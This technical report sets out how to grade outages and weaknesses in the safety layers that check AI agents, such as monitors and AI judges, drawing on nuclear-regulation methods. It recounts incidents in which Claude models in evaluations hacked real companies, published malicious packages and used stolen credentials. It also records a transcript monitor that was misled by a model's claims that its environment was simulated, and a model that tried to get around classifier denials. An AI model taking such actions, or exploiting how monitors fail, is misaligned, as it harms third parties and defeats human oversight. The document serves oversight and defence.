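A layer with miss rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching all of n independent test cases. If p is 1%, that chance falls below 5% at 299 cases. So if a layer catches all 299, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

| Tests passed without a miss | Miss rate is below | Credit is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 1 |
| 299 | 1% | 2 |
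| 2,995 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 4 |

Each further point takes about ten times as many tests. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 tests if there are no misses and 473 if there is one. After n tests without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 / n.

The tests have to be independent. If a team writes 30 attacks and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 prompts but perhaps only a little more than 30 independent tests, because a layer that detects one wording of an attack will probably detect the others.

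When a test records some misses, an exact interval gives the range of miss rates that fit the count. In Yang's study, 7 of 560 harmful actions got past both the rule layer and Claude Opus, and the 95% interval given earlier runs from 0.50% to 2.56%. If the true rate were 0.50%, 7 or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 2.56%, 7 or fewer would be equally rare. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.33% to 2.17%, which makes the pair look safer than the data justify.

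A company that already has an estimate can update it with new tests using Bayes' rule. The team with the dead monitor had guessed that it misses 1 attempt in 10. Suppose the team gives that guess the weight of 20 imaginary tests with 2 misses. It then plants 100 harmful actions, and the monitor misses 3. The new estimate is

(2 + 3) / (20 + 100) = 4.2%

with a 95% range of 1.4% to 8.4%. (In statistical terms, a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 18 becomes one with parameters 5 and 115.) The monitor's credit rises from 1 point to about 1.4.

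The team had to judge how much weight to give its first guess. If it had treated the guess as equivalent to 200 tests with 20 misses, the answer would have been 7.7%, and the hundred real tests would have had little effect. A rater should state the weight along with the result and check whether a different weight would change the decision.

### Failures that nobody notices

A miss rate from tests describes a layer that is running. If a layer can stop without anyone noticing, a rater also needs to know how much of the time it is down. Suppose silent faults occur at a rate λ, and someone tests the layer at intervals of T. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half an interval before a test reveals it. The average share of time out of service is therefore roughly

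λ × T / 2

This is the same reasoning that leads nuclear inspectors to count half the time since a pump last worked.

The table applies this to a monitor that fails silently twice a year. The last column gives the maximum credit for the monitor, assuming it catches everything while running.

| Time between tests | Share of time down | Most credit possible |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.3% | 2.6 |
| One week | 1.9% | 1.7 |
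| One month | 8.3% | 1.1 |
| Three months | 25% | 0.6 |

The formula slightly overstates the downtime when the interval is long. The exact figures are 7.9% for monthly tests and 21% for quarterly ones. The formula also leaves out the time staff take to fix the monitor, so a company should add it.

A rater can calculate the overall miss rate with the earlier formula for partial coverage, replacing the unwatched share with the share of time the monitor is down. A monitor that misses 1 attempt in 10 while running misses 11.7% overall with weekly tests and 17.5% with monthly ones. Downtime matters far more for a better monitor. One that misses only 1 attempt in 1,000 while running still misses about 2% overall with weekly tests, so it should get 1.7 points instead of 3. A rater can leave out the downtime if records prove that the monitor was working throughout the period being rated.

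A useful way to test a monitor is to run a harmless imitation of a harmful action and check that the monitor flags it and the alert reaches the person on call. Checking only that the software is running would miss a monitor that reads an empty log or sends its alerts to an abandoned mailbox.

Tests that miss some kinds of fault can leave a long outage undiscovered. Suppose weekly tests reveal four in five of the monitor's faults, and an annual audit reveals the rest. The faults found by the weekly tests cause downtime of about 1.5%. Those left for the audit occur 0.4 times a year but last six months on average, so they cause downtime of about 18%. The company would gain much more from improving the test than from running it every day.

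The failure rate is usually uncertain too. Two silent failures in one year are consistent with a true rate from 0.24 to 7.2 a year. With weekly tests, the layer would be down 0.2% to 6.9% of the time. The company may also have had failures it never discovered.

An incident at METR shows how one silent failure can follow another. In March 2026 one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that a flaw silently disabled the login check for several days. The software "failed open", meaning it let everyone in when the check stopped working. An attacker took a key that gives access to AI models and used it for three weeks. METR had trouble distinguishing the attacker's use from its own because its researchers routinely generate heavy traffic.

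A weekly login test might have come too late, since the server was exposed for only some days. Trying to log in without a password right after the software went live, and daily after that, would have had a better chance of catching the exposure. The three weeks are the detection time of a different layer, the checks on how much the key was used. METR later added spending alerts to its keys where it could. METR (2026) believes nobody accessed sensitive information and considers the incident a near miss.

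### How test results can mislead

Running many tests can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number. This can happen when test cases contain clues that real cases lack. In 126 of the 560 harmful cases, the description that Yang hid from the judges included a word that gave the answer away. Yang measured the effect of the descriptions on a DeepSeek judge, using the group of unfamiliar actions. The judge stopped all 87 harmful actions when it saw the descriptions, but missed or merely referred 7 of them when it did not.

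Cases can also drop out of a test for reasons related to how dangerous they are. When Yang ran Claude Haiku on the risky code snippets from RedCode-Exec, a platform filter blocked every reply for 40 of them. Yang had to exclude those snippets from the comparison and notes that the omissions were not random. If the filter reacted to the most obviously harmful code, the judges' scores on the remaining snippets may be a poor guide to how the judges would have handled the excluded ones.

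Results from a fixed set of test cases are a poor guide to how a layer will perform against an attacker who learns. METR's tester needed three weeks to find a strategy that Anthropic's monitors almost never caught, and no set of attacks written before then would have included it.

Mistakes in the labels are harder to notice. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions and the monitor flags 80 of them. Staff learn of 5 others from complaints and never discover the remaining 15. The company then records 85 harmful actions and 5 misses, a miss rate of 6%, when the true rate is 20%. The error arises because the monitor being measured also supplied most of the labels.

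Mistakes by the people who check a monitor's alerts can also make the monitor look less accurate than it is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reviewers who dismissed some of an automated monitor's warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A test that treated those verdicts as correct would have counted the monitor's accurate warnings as errors. Reviewers can avoid some of these mistakes by judging a mixture of flagged and unflagged cases without seeing what the monitor decided. Where harmful actions are very rare, planted cases are more practical, because a random sample of unflagged traffic would contain almost none.

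### When the component has changed

Old results may describe a version of a layer that is no longer in use. In Yang's study, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches. It judged 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar group but only 32% of those in the group the rule layer's developers had used for tuning, so comparing Opus's performance on the two groups would partly mean comparing two versions of the model.

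Yang had planned to use only the verdicts of the version that handled most batches. That would have discarded half of the harmful actions, so Yang dropped the rule, disclosed the change and reported results for both versions. Twelve of the 50 substitutions followed a refusal by the requested model. Most of the others left almost no trace, so Yang recommends recording which model replied to each call.

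Even the same model version can behave differently under different conditions. In two of Yang's runs recorded as using the same version of Sonnet, the judge raised false alarms on 6 of the 379 acceptable actions in one run and 76 in the other. The version of Opus that missed 48 harmful actions in one run missed 72 in another. The runs differed in details such as the wording of the instructions and how many cases the model received at once. Judging cases one at a time instead of in batches changed 10% to 16% of verdicts.

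A company therefore needs to rerun its tests after it changes the model, the instructions or the batch size. It can still use the old results by giving them less weight in the Bayesian calculation, for example by counting 300 old tests as 30, and let new tests replace them. The size of the reduction is a guess, but it should be larger when the change affects how the layer decides.

### Anthropic's review of its evaluation sessions

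A company that discovers a failed layer usually searches its logs for harm. Anthropic's search in the summer of 2026 shows how much a finding of no harm depends on which sessions the company searches.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents within a day. The incidents involved six runs, and Claude attacked the same company in four of them. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

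The review missed the sessions that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. Anthropic staff came across those sessions in August, while gathering material for METR. The company disclosed the incident on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

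All four incidents involved the accidental internet connection described earlier.

| Model | What it did | What halted or limited the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target and copied user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems ran, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The public registry removed the package within an hour |
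| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model decided that the target was real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another party's machine after trying to abandon an impossible task | The session used up its allowance of tokens |

Anthropic's monitoring did not stop any of these attacks, although each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six harmful runs, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. The reviewer would then have had to recognise the attack.

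### What a clean search can support

Suppose a search covers a share c of the relevant sessions and recognises a share s of the incidents in them. If incidents are as common in the omitted sessions as in the covered ones, the search finds any one incident with probability d = c × s. If M independent incidents occurred, the chance of finding none is (1 − d)^M. The table shows how many incidents a search that finds none rules out at 95% confidence.

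| Coverage | Share recognised | Chance of finding any one incident | A clean search rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 1 or more |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 3 or more |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 5 or more |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 11 or more |

The assumption about omitted sessions is the weak point because those sessions may have differed from the rest. The ones Anthropic overlooked contained the earliest of the four incidents, which involved an early version of an older model. Since a search provides no direct evidence about sessions it never covered, a company should count its sessions from a separate record, such as its computing bills, and compare that count with the number of transcripts searched.

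Raftari argues that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its transcripts are complete, its logs are intact and its search is sensitive, and unless someone independent has checked. METR's work for Anthropic could provide that independent check. Anthropic has agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and its employees may share confidential information with METR.

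After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Coverage was far better this time, but finding four known incidents again is a small test of the search's sensitivity. A search that detected only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. At that sensitivity, it would not be very surprising if the search had missed up to four more incidents. The true sensitivity may well be much higher. But Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, and all of them came from exercises built by one partner, so a different kind of incident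 might be harder to find.

Planting imitation incidents in the transcripts would measure the search's sensitivity better. If the search found all 59 planted incidents in a varied set, we could be 95% confident that its sensitivity was above 95%. The imitations should include persuasive explanations of why the model's actions are harmless, because these can fool an AI reviewer.

Other clean results need the same information before a rater can use them as numbers. METR scanned its own evaluations and has no evidence that agents hacked anyone outside them, but it calls the scan initial. Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for escapes from its sandbox. It found none that reached forbidden outside systems, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used. Those findings make the clean result more believable because they show that the search could detect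 at least some problems.

### Published tests of filters and monitors

Anthropic has also replayed the first three incidents through safeguards that were not running at the time. The results are more useful to a rater than a general claim that monitoring works, because they show which layer would have reacted to which attack.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
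| Filters against hacking | Blocked, with over 40% of turns flagged | Blocked, with over 40% of turns flagged | Blocked, with over 40% of turns flagged |
| Classifier that checks actions before they run | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions and probably missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model had described the harm |

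The percentages in different rows are not comparable. With the filters, one flagged turn ends the session, so flagging 40% of turns is much more than enough to end it. The action classifier, part of auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool, only denies the action and lets the agent try another. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a denial, though only in simple ways. Anthropic expects the classifier would have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 attacks but could not have been relied on to stop the third attack.

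The test was also easy for the filters at first. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. A real attacker would not state that purpose, so the scores for the actions alone are the better evidence.

The transcript monitor failed on Mythos 5 because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated these statements as evidence that the activity was permitted. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the user messages and the record of tool use, without the model's reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. A model's reasoning can therefore help or mislead a monitor, and a company could reduce the danger by running the monitor both with and without that reasoning.

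These results don't give a miss rate for ordinary use. A layer that catches three incidents out of three could still have a true miss rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, and these three all came from similar exercises. Anthropic does not use the filters or the action classifier in hacking evaluations, because they would flag too much there. False alarms matter for a rating too, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every incident but could not be left on.

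Anthropic reports that its newest monitors, which can block an action and end the run, reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But it built them after the incidents to detect that kind of behaviour. A layer often does better on cases its developers had in mind, as Yang's rule layer did, so tests on unfamiliar escape attempts would be stronger evidence.

A single success in operation can be just as misleading. In July, Anthropic reported that its most recent model had stopped attacking once it realised the target was real. Anthropic called this consistent with more advanced models responding better, though it wanted more tests. When it later restarted the model many times from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off in only about 5.5% of attempts. A rater who had counted the model's judgement as a safety layer because of the original run would have greatly overrated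 it.

### Asking experts when there are no counts

For some inputs, a company has no data from incidents or tests. For example, it may need to know how often its monitor would miss an agent that has studied the monitor, but no one may ever have observed such an agent. In these cases, the company can use expert elicitation, a structured way of turning experts' judgement into an estimate with a stated range.

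Questions for experts should be specific enough to answer with a number, such as "If an agent that knows the monitor's instructions tried to copy code 100 times, how many attempts would the monitor miss?" rather than "Is the monitor reliable?" Each expert should write down a lowest plausible number, a best estimate and a highest plausible number before hearing the others, since people tend to shift their estimates towards those of whoever speaks first. A few questions with known answers, such as results from past tests that the experts have not seen, help show whose ranges are too narrow.

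Wisakanto and colleagues propose a similarly disciplined framework for AI. Assessors split a complicated scenario into parts they can analyse, compare each part with reference examples, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. For example, experts may find it easier to estimate how often an agent would open the monitor's configuration file, and then how often it would exploit what it read, than to make a single estimate of the chance of a leak. Separate estimates also show where the experts disagree.

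Suppose three experts estimate the monitor's miss rate against such an agent at 5%, 20% and 60%. The ordinary average is 28%, and the geometric mean, which averages on a log scale, is 18%. Neither shows that the estimates range from 1.3 points of credit to 0.2, so the rater should calculate the risk across the whole range. In the outage example, even the highest estimate, a 60% miss rate, would add a risk of only 0.0045. If the company takes special action only above 0.01, the experts' disagreement does not affect the decision.

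Agreement between experts can be less informative than it looks, because they may all have read the same few published tests. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no stable scientific consensus about the most advanced AI systems, and they attribute this to the pace of change. A year-old estimate may also describe a model that nobody uses now.

Anthropic's account shows how quickly an informed judgement can change. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than failures of the models' values and judgement, mainly because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, it had replayed the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing the internet was simulated. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said. Its researchers still sometimes disagreed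 about what the evidence meant.

The rater should therefore treat an expert's estimate as the starting guess in a Bayesian calculation and give it the weight of only a few tests. The company with three disagreeing experts could give an agent the monitor's instructions and have it make 20 imitation attempts. If the monitor missed 9 of them, the 5% estimate would be untenable, and the rater should trust that expert's other estimates less.

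## Combining the estimates into a grade

Once a rater has an estimate for every input, calculating the grade takes a few minutes. Choosing the scale and finding out which inputs the grade depends on take longer.

### A complete rating

Suppose a company's agents work on customers' systems. A rule layer and an AI judge check every action before it runs. A faulty update turns the rule layer off for ten days while the judge keeps working. Staff can sometimes stop or undo a harmful action that gets past the checks. The end state is a harmful action that staff fail to stop or undo, such as the permanent loss of a customer's database.

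| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the outage | 10 days | Measured, from the configuration history |
| Harmful attempts by the agents | 200 a year | Assumed |
| Timing of the attempts | Even, so 5.5 in ten days | Assumed |
| Share that both layers miss | 1.25% | Borrowed from Yang |
| Share that the judge alone misses | 10.5% | Borrowed from Yang |
| Share of missed actions that staff fail to stop or undo | 50% | Assumed |
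| Effect of the outage on the agents and staff | None | Assumed |

The company and its records are invented. The two miss rates are real, but Yang measured them on test cases, with no attacker adapting to the layers.

If N is the expected number of attempts, m₀ the normal miss rate, m₁ the miss rate during the outage and h the share of missed actions that staff fail to stop or undo, the risk increase is

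ΔR = N × (m₁ − m₀) × h = 5.5 × (0.105 − 0.0125) × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

The company should expect about 0.25 extra permanent harms from the outage. The expected total for the ten days is 0.29, compared with 0.03 in a normal ten days. The chance of at least one permanent harm rose from about 3% to 25%.

Turning this into a grade requires a scale. Suppose the company decides it can tolerate one permanent harm a year and grades each finding by the share of that allowance it uses.

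| Grade | Expected extra harms |
|---|---|
| Minor | Up to 0.01 |
| Moderate | Above 0.01, up to 0.1 |
| Major | Above 0.1, up to 1 |
| Severe | Above 1 |

The finding is Major.

### Which input decides the grade

The rater now changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. The ranges for the two miss rates reflect the chance variation in Yang's counts. The other ranges are judgements about what is plausible.

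| Input | Range tried | Risk increase | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 to 2,000 | 0.025 to 2.5 | Moderate to Severe |
| Length of the outage | 5 to 15 days | 0.13 to 0.38 | Major |
| Share that both layers miss | 0.5% to 2.6% | 0.27 to 0.22 | Major |
| Share that the judge alone misses | 8% to 13% | 0.18 to 0.32 | Major |
| Share that staff fail to stop or undo | 10% to 100% | 0.05 to 0.51 | Moderate or Major |

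The grade depends most on the number of attempts. It drops to Moderate below about 79 attempts a year and rises to Severe above about 790. A staff failure rate under 20% can lower the grade, but no failure rate can raise it. These are the two inputs the company assumed, so it should measure them first.

Logs may provide the yearly rate of attempts. If the two layers blocked 197 attempts in the past year, chance variation leaves that rate uncertain by only about 15% either way, which is far too little to change the grade. A drill can provide the staff's failure rate. If staff failed in 10 of 20 realistic exercises, their true failure rate is probably between 27% and 73%, and the finding stays Major across that range.

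The narrow range for the judge covers only actions like the ones in Yang's tests. If the agents attempt unfamiliar actions and the judge misses more than about 38% of them, the finding becomes Severe. A rater should therefore state in the rating which kinds of action it covers.

### When a small increase hides a weak system

A second company uses two similar judges instead of a rule layer and a judge. One of the judges is off for ten days. Everything else is the same, including the 200 attempts a year. In Yang's tests, two such judges together missed 5.2% of harmful actions and one alone missed 10.5%, so the risk increase is

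5.5 × (0.105 − 0.052) × 0.5 ≈ 0.15

During the outages, each company depended on one judge that missed 10.5% of attempts, so their customers were in equal danger. The second company's increase is still little more than half as large, because its two judges protected customers less to begin with. If both outages had lasted six days, the first company's finding would be Major at 0.15, while the second company's would be only Moderate at 0.09, even though its system was weaker.

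The difference is larger over a full year. With both layers working, the first company should expect 1.25 permanent harms a year and the second 5.2. The outage adds 20% to the first company's yearly total and 3% to the second's. Both companies exceed their tolerance of one harm a year even with both layers working, and neither could learn this from the grades of its findings.

In the extreme case, an attacker can get past both layers at will, so both miss rates are 100%. The rule layer was giving no protection, so losing it adds no risk and the finding is Minor.

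A report can prevent this misunderstanding by giving both the increase in risk and the remaining risk, which is the risk during the degraded condition with whatever protection was left. The engineer in MIRI's series writes that decision-makers in mature industries usually see something similar, namely the risk before any action, the proposed actions, and the risk left over afterwards. He knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk left over from its work.

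The increase is still better than remaining risk for ranking repairs. The second company's remaining risk would be high for every finding, even one about a layer that had never caught anything, so grading by remaining risk would give nearly all findings the same grade, and the company couldn't tell which repair would help. Remaining risk is better for deciding whether the system should be running at all.

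### Two layers off at once

Suppose the first company loses both its rule layer and its judge for the same ten days, through unrelated mistakes. Nothing is then checking the agents' actions, so the share of harmful actions missed rises from 1.25% to 100%, or by 99 percentage points. A rater who assesses each mistake as though the other layer were working would find an increase of only 9 points from losing the rule layer and 12 from losing the judge. The 12-point figure reflects Yang's tests, in which the rule layer alone misses 13.4% of harmful actions.

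| Ten-day condition | Normal risk | Remaining risk | Increase | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer off, judge working | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.25 | Major |
| Judge off, rule layer working | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.33 | Major |
| Both off | 0.03 | 2.74 | 2.71 | Severe |
| One of two similar judges off | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | Major |

(The figures are rounded.) The combined increase is more than four times the sum of the two separate increases, so adding the individual ratings does not solve the problem.

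When outages overlap only in part, as they usually do, the rater can divide the calendar into periods according to which layers were working and add up the increases for those periods. Suppose the rule layer and the judge were each off for ten days, and the outages overlapped for three. The seven days with only the rule layer off add 0.18, the seven with only the judge off add 0.23, and the three with both off add 0.81. The total is 1.2, which is Severe. Two-thirds of that total comes from the three days, out of seventeen, when both layers were off.

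This calculation requires a shared record of outages. If the team that owns the rule layer and the team that owns the judge keep separate logs, each may close a Major finding without anyone noticing the three days of overlap. A simple rule is to search for every other open or recent finding on the same system before settling a grade.

### The case for rating each mistake separately

The NRC rates independent findings separately even when they overlap, so that chance does not affect the grade. If it did, two companies that made the same mistake would get different grades, and nobody could use past ratings as a guide.

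The rule also accounts for some coincidences, because the baseline includes ordinary downtime. Suppose the judge is off 1% of the time for routine reasons. Losing the rule layer raises the miss rate by 9.3 points when the judge is working and by 86.6 points when it isn't, for a weighted average of about 10.1 points. This average includes the typical overlap and leaves out only the unusual bad luck of a particular week.

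The nuclear rule depends on two conditions that an AI company may not meet. First, the overlap has to be a coincidence, so a rater should look for a shared cause, such as a common configuration file, before treating two outages as unrelated. Second, somebody has to add up the findings afterwards, as the NRC does with its Action Matrix. A company without an equivalent would not see the combined risk.

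An AI company can keep the advantages of both methods by grading each finding separately and also grading the combined condition. A finding's own grade determines how thoroughly the company investigates that mistake, and the combined grade determines what the company tells its managers, its customers and any regulator about the danger. The company should label each grade clearly, because a team that made one of two mistakes might otherwise take the combined grade as a grade of its own work.

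### Where the boundaries come from

The four grades above depend on the company's decision to tolerate one permanent harm a year, and the right tolerance can't be calculated from the estimates. If the company tolerated one every ten years instead, every boundary would be ten times lower and the ten-day outage would be Severe.

Older industries at least have customary figures for acceptable risk. The engineer in MIRI's series estimates very roughly that the highest risk industry routinely accepts from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year, about the same as an average American's risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and choose to go. For catastrophic risks, the engineer mentions the physicist Arthur Compton, who resolved to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the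 atmosphere was above 3 in a million.

No such agreement exists for AI, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). The paper draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the everyday risks that people normally accept, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. He also thought that in a democracy experts should calculate risks and let others decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision, and that the lower standards they set are then used to justify putting unsafe systems into military service.

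This argument applies to grade boundaries too. If a company sets its own tolerance, it can make almost any finding Minor, and "Minor" sounds like a judgement that the risk is acceptable. Current rules leave companies much of this freedom. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk (*Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose those thresholds. The law itself defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no minimum probability.

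A company with 30 open findings has to decide which to fix first, and it can't wait for a legislature to set a tolerance. It can reduce the danger that Khlaaf and Myers West describe by using the boundaries only to set priorities, publishing the tolerance and the reasons for it, and never citing a low grade as proof that a system is safe enough. As with the end states, it should choose the boundaries before rating anything.

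A risk is not tolerable just because a human employee would create the same risk. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. An employee might delete one database by mistake, while a fleet of agents running the same model could delete a hundred in an hour.

Sometimes a company can derive a boundary from one that is more widely accepted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that regulators agreed to tolerate a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack made possible by AI, and experts thought that serious help from a model would lead to such an attack 1 time in 1,000. The limit for "the model gives serious help" would then be 1 in 1,000 a year. The method is logical, but any error in the experts' figure shifts the boundary by the same factor.

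### Defects of risk matrices

Many companies would put a finding on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The colour of each square is the grade. The method is quick and most managers already know it, but it loses information in ways that can change which finding ranks first.

Each band on a matrix usually covers a factor of ten, so a finding can be graded as high as one with a much larger expected loss, or even higher. For example, the likelihood bands might run from 1% to 10% and from 10% to 100%, and one severity band from $1 million to $10 million. A finding with a 12% chance of causing a $1.2 million loss has an expected loss of $144,000, and a finding with a 9% chance of causing a $9 million loss has an expected loss of $810,000. Both are in the same severity band, but the first is in the higher likelihood band, so its grade is at least as high.

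Labelling the bands with words such as "unlikely" and "serious" but no numbers makes the problem worse, because two raters can put the same finding in different squares even when they agree on the facts. They may also have different harms in mind. One might rate the severity of the worst case and the other the severity of the most probable case. Either might then combine that severity with the likelihood of a different outcome.

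The grade can also depend on how a team divides outages into findings. In the worked example, a 50-day outage adds 1.3 expected harms and is graded Severe. Five 10-day outages together add the same risk, but each is graded only Major. A team that wants to avoid a Severe grade could therefore close and reopen the same finding every week or two. Treating all outages with the same cause as a single finding prevents this.

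The NRC's colour matrix avoids the confusion over severity, because the end state is fixed and both axes measure probability. It still has rounding errors. In the worked example, 5.5 attempts round to 10, and the judge's miss rate rounds to 1 in 10. The staff's failure rate of 50% gives only 0.3 points of layer credit, which rounds to 0. The remaining risk comes out as 1, about three and a half times the exact figure of 0.29.

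A company can use a grid for screening if errors of this size would not change its response. It should use the unrounded figures for any finding near a boundary, and keep those figures in the record for every finding, because two findings with the same colour may differ in risk by a factor of nine.

### When the estimate spans every grade

Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty. If there could be 20 to 2,000 attempts a year and staff could fail 10% to 100% of the time, the risk increase is between 0.005 and 5.1. That range covers all four grades, so reporting the middle of it as "0.25, Major" would suggest that the company knows more than it does.

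The NRC uses its qualitative procedure, Appendix M, for such cases, and explains why in its *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019). The document describes an accident whose frequency is very uncertain and which the remaining equipment would probably fail to stop. A small change in the assumed frequency could then change the grade and the regulator's response. The NRC distinguishes three sources of such uncertainty: imprecise inputs, a model that describes the plant wrongly, and a model that leaves something out. Analysts can calculate the effect of the first and test alternatives for the second, but they cannot calculate the effect of what the model leaves out.

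The procedure begins with a rough estimate to rule out grades. In the worked case, suppose the judge blocked five attempts during the outage. Allowing for chance and for what the judge missed, there were probably between 2 and 13 attempts. With the full range for staff failures, the risk increase is between about 0.02 and 1.2. This makes Minor very unlikely, and Severe is possible only if nearly everything went badly.

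Managers then weigh a set of qualitative factors to choose among the grades that are left.

| NRC factor | In the worked case |
|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Only one check remained before an action ran |
| Safety margin | Unknown, since nobody has tested the judge on harder cases |
| Extent of the condition | The update affected this rule layer and no other |
| Degree of degradation | Complete loss of the layer |
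| Exposure time | Ten days, according to reliable records |
| Recovery | Staff had no written procedure and had never practised |

Moderate seems too low given the first and last factors, and Severe seems too high because there is no sign that the outage spread to other layers. Major is therefore a reasonable grade.

This method has its own weaknesses. Managers may count exposure time, the degree of degradation and recovery twice, because the estimate already includes them. The NRC also warns that a deliberately pessimistic first estimate can influence the later discussion, and that in a complex system it can be hard to tell which assumptions are pessimistic. For example, the risk increase falls to zero under the seemingly cautious assumption that an attacker can get past both layers at will.

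NRC staff began to develop a more formal, numerical way to combine the factors. They dropped it after feedback from inside and outside the agency, partly because inspectors were using the procedure less often by then. The grade still depends on judgement. An AI company that uses this method should record why it could not rule out the other grades and what measurement would let it do so. In this case, the measurement would be a set of recovery drills, which the company could run in a week.

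### What a grade should trigger

A grade is useful only if it affects what people do. According to the engineer in MIRI's series, well-run US oil and gas companies tolerate a risk in the second-highest zone only for as long as it takes to schedule and carry out repairs, and they watch it closely in the meantime. If they can't reduce a risk in the highest zone even temporarily, they can shut down the whole plant. An AI company could use a similar scale of responses.

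| Grade | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | The layer's owner repairs it and records the cause |
| Moderate | The owner also checks other products for the same fault and meets a repair deadline |
| Major | The company adds temporary monitoring, restricts the riskiest actions, and has another team review the cause |
| Severe | The company pauses the affected use until it has restored enough protection, and tells senior managers and any authority that needs to know |

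These responses suit a finding that the company rates after the fact. But if the layer is still off, someone has to decide within hours whether the agents may continue, and that decision should depend on the remaining risk. The first company should expect a permanent harm about every 35 days with only the rule layer off, and about every four days with both layers off. If the repair takes two days, the company might be justified in letting the agents continue under extra supervision in the first case, but hardly in the second.

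Restrictions can be narrower than a full pause. If 90% of the permanent harm would come from agents deleting customers' data, the company can withdraw that permission and let the agents continue with everything else. The remaining risk falls by 90%, provided the agents cannot do the same damage some other way. Asking a person to approve each deletion would disrupt less work, but the company would have to estimate how often the approver would miss a harmful one.

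The company should also decide beforehand which tests a repaired layer must pass before it lifts a restriction.

### Who assigns the grade

A layer's owners know it best but also have the most to lose from a high grade. The engineer in MIRI's series notes that companies usually try every other option, often including motivated reasoning, before accepting that a risk is in the highest zone. The owners should therefore supply the facts and check them for errors, while someone from a different part of the company assigns the grade. For Major and Severe findings, that person also needs the authority to restrict the agents without first asking the product team.

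The NRC considers a process objective if different people who use the same inputs and assumptions reach the same result. A company can test this by having two raters independently grade a sample of findings. If their grades differ, either the rules are unclear or the raters chose different inputs, and the company can find out which.

NRC managers may depart from the written procedure, but such decisions should be extremely rare, and nobody may use one as a precedent. The agency assigns a colour only to findings that have gone through the full process, so an analyst's quick estimate doesn't get one. An AI company should do the same, because an engineer who writes "probably Minor" in a chat message on the first day can easily influence everyone who looks at the finding later.

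An outside review is worthwhile when the grade will affect whether the company releases a model or reports a problem. The reviewer should be able to see the logs and repeat the calculation, since someone who sees only the final grade can't challenge the assumptions behind it.

### Whether the law requires a report

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish four stages. A hazard is a flaw in a system. It becomes a situation once the system comes into contact with the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did. If a layer was off while agents worked on customers' systems, that was a situation. If an agent then tried to delete a database and staff stopped it at the last moment, the company also had a near miss.

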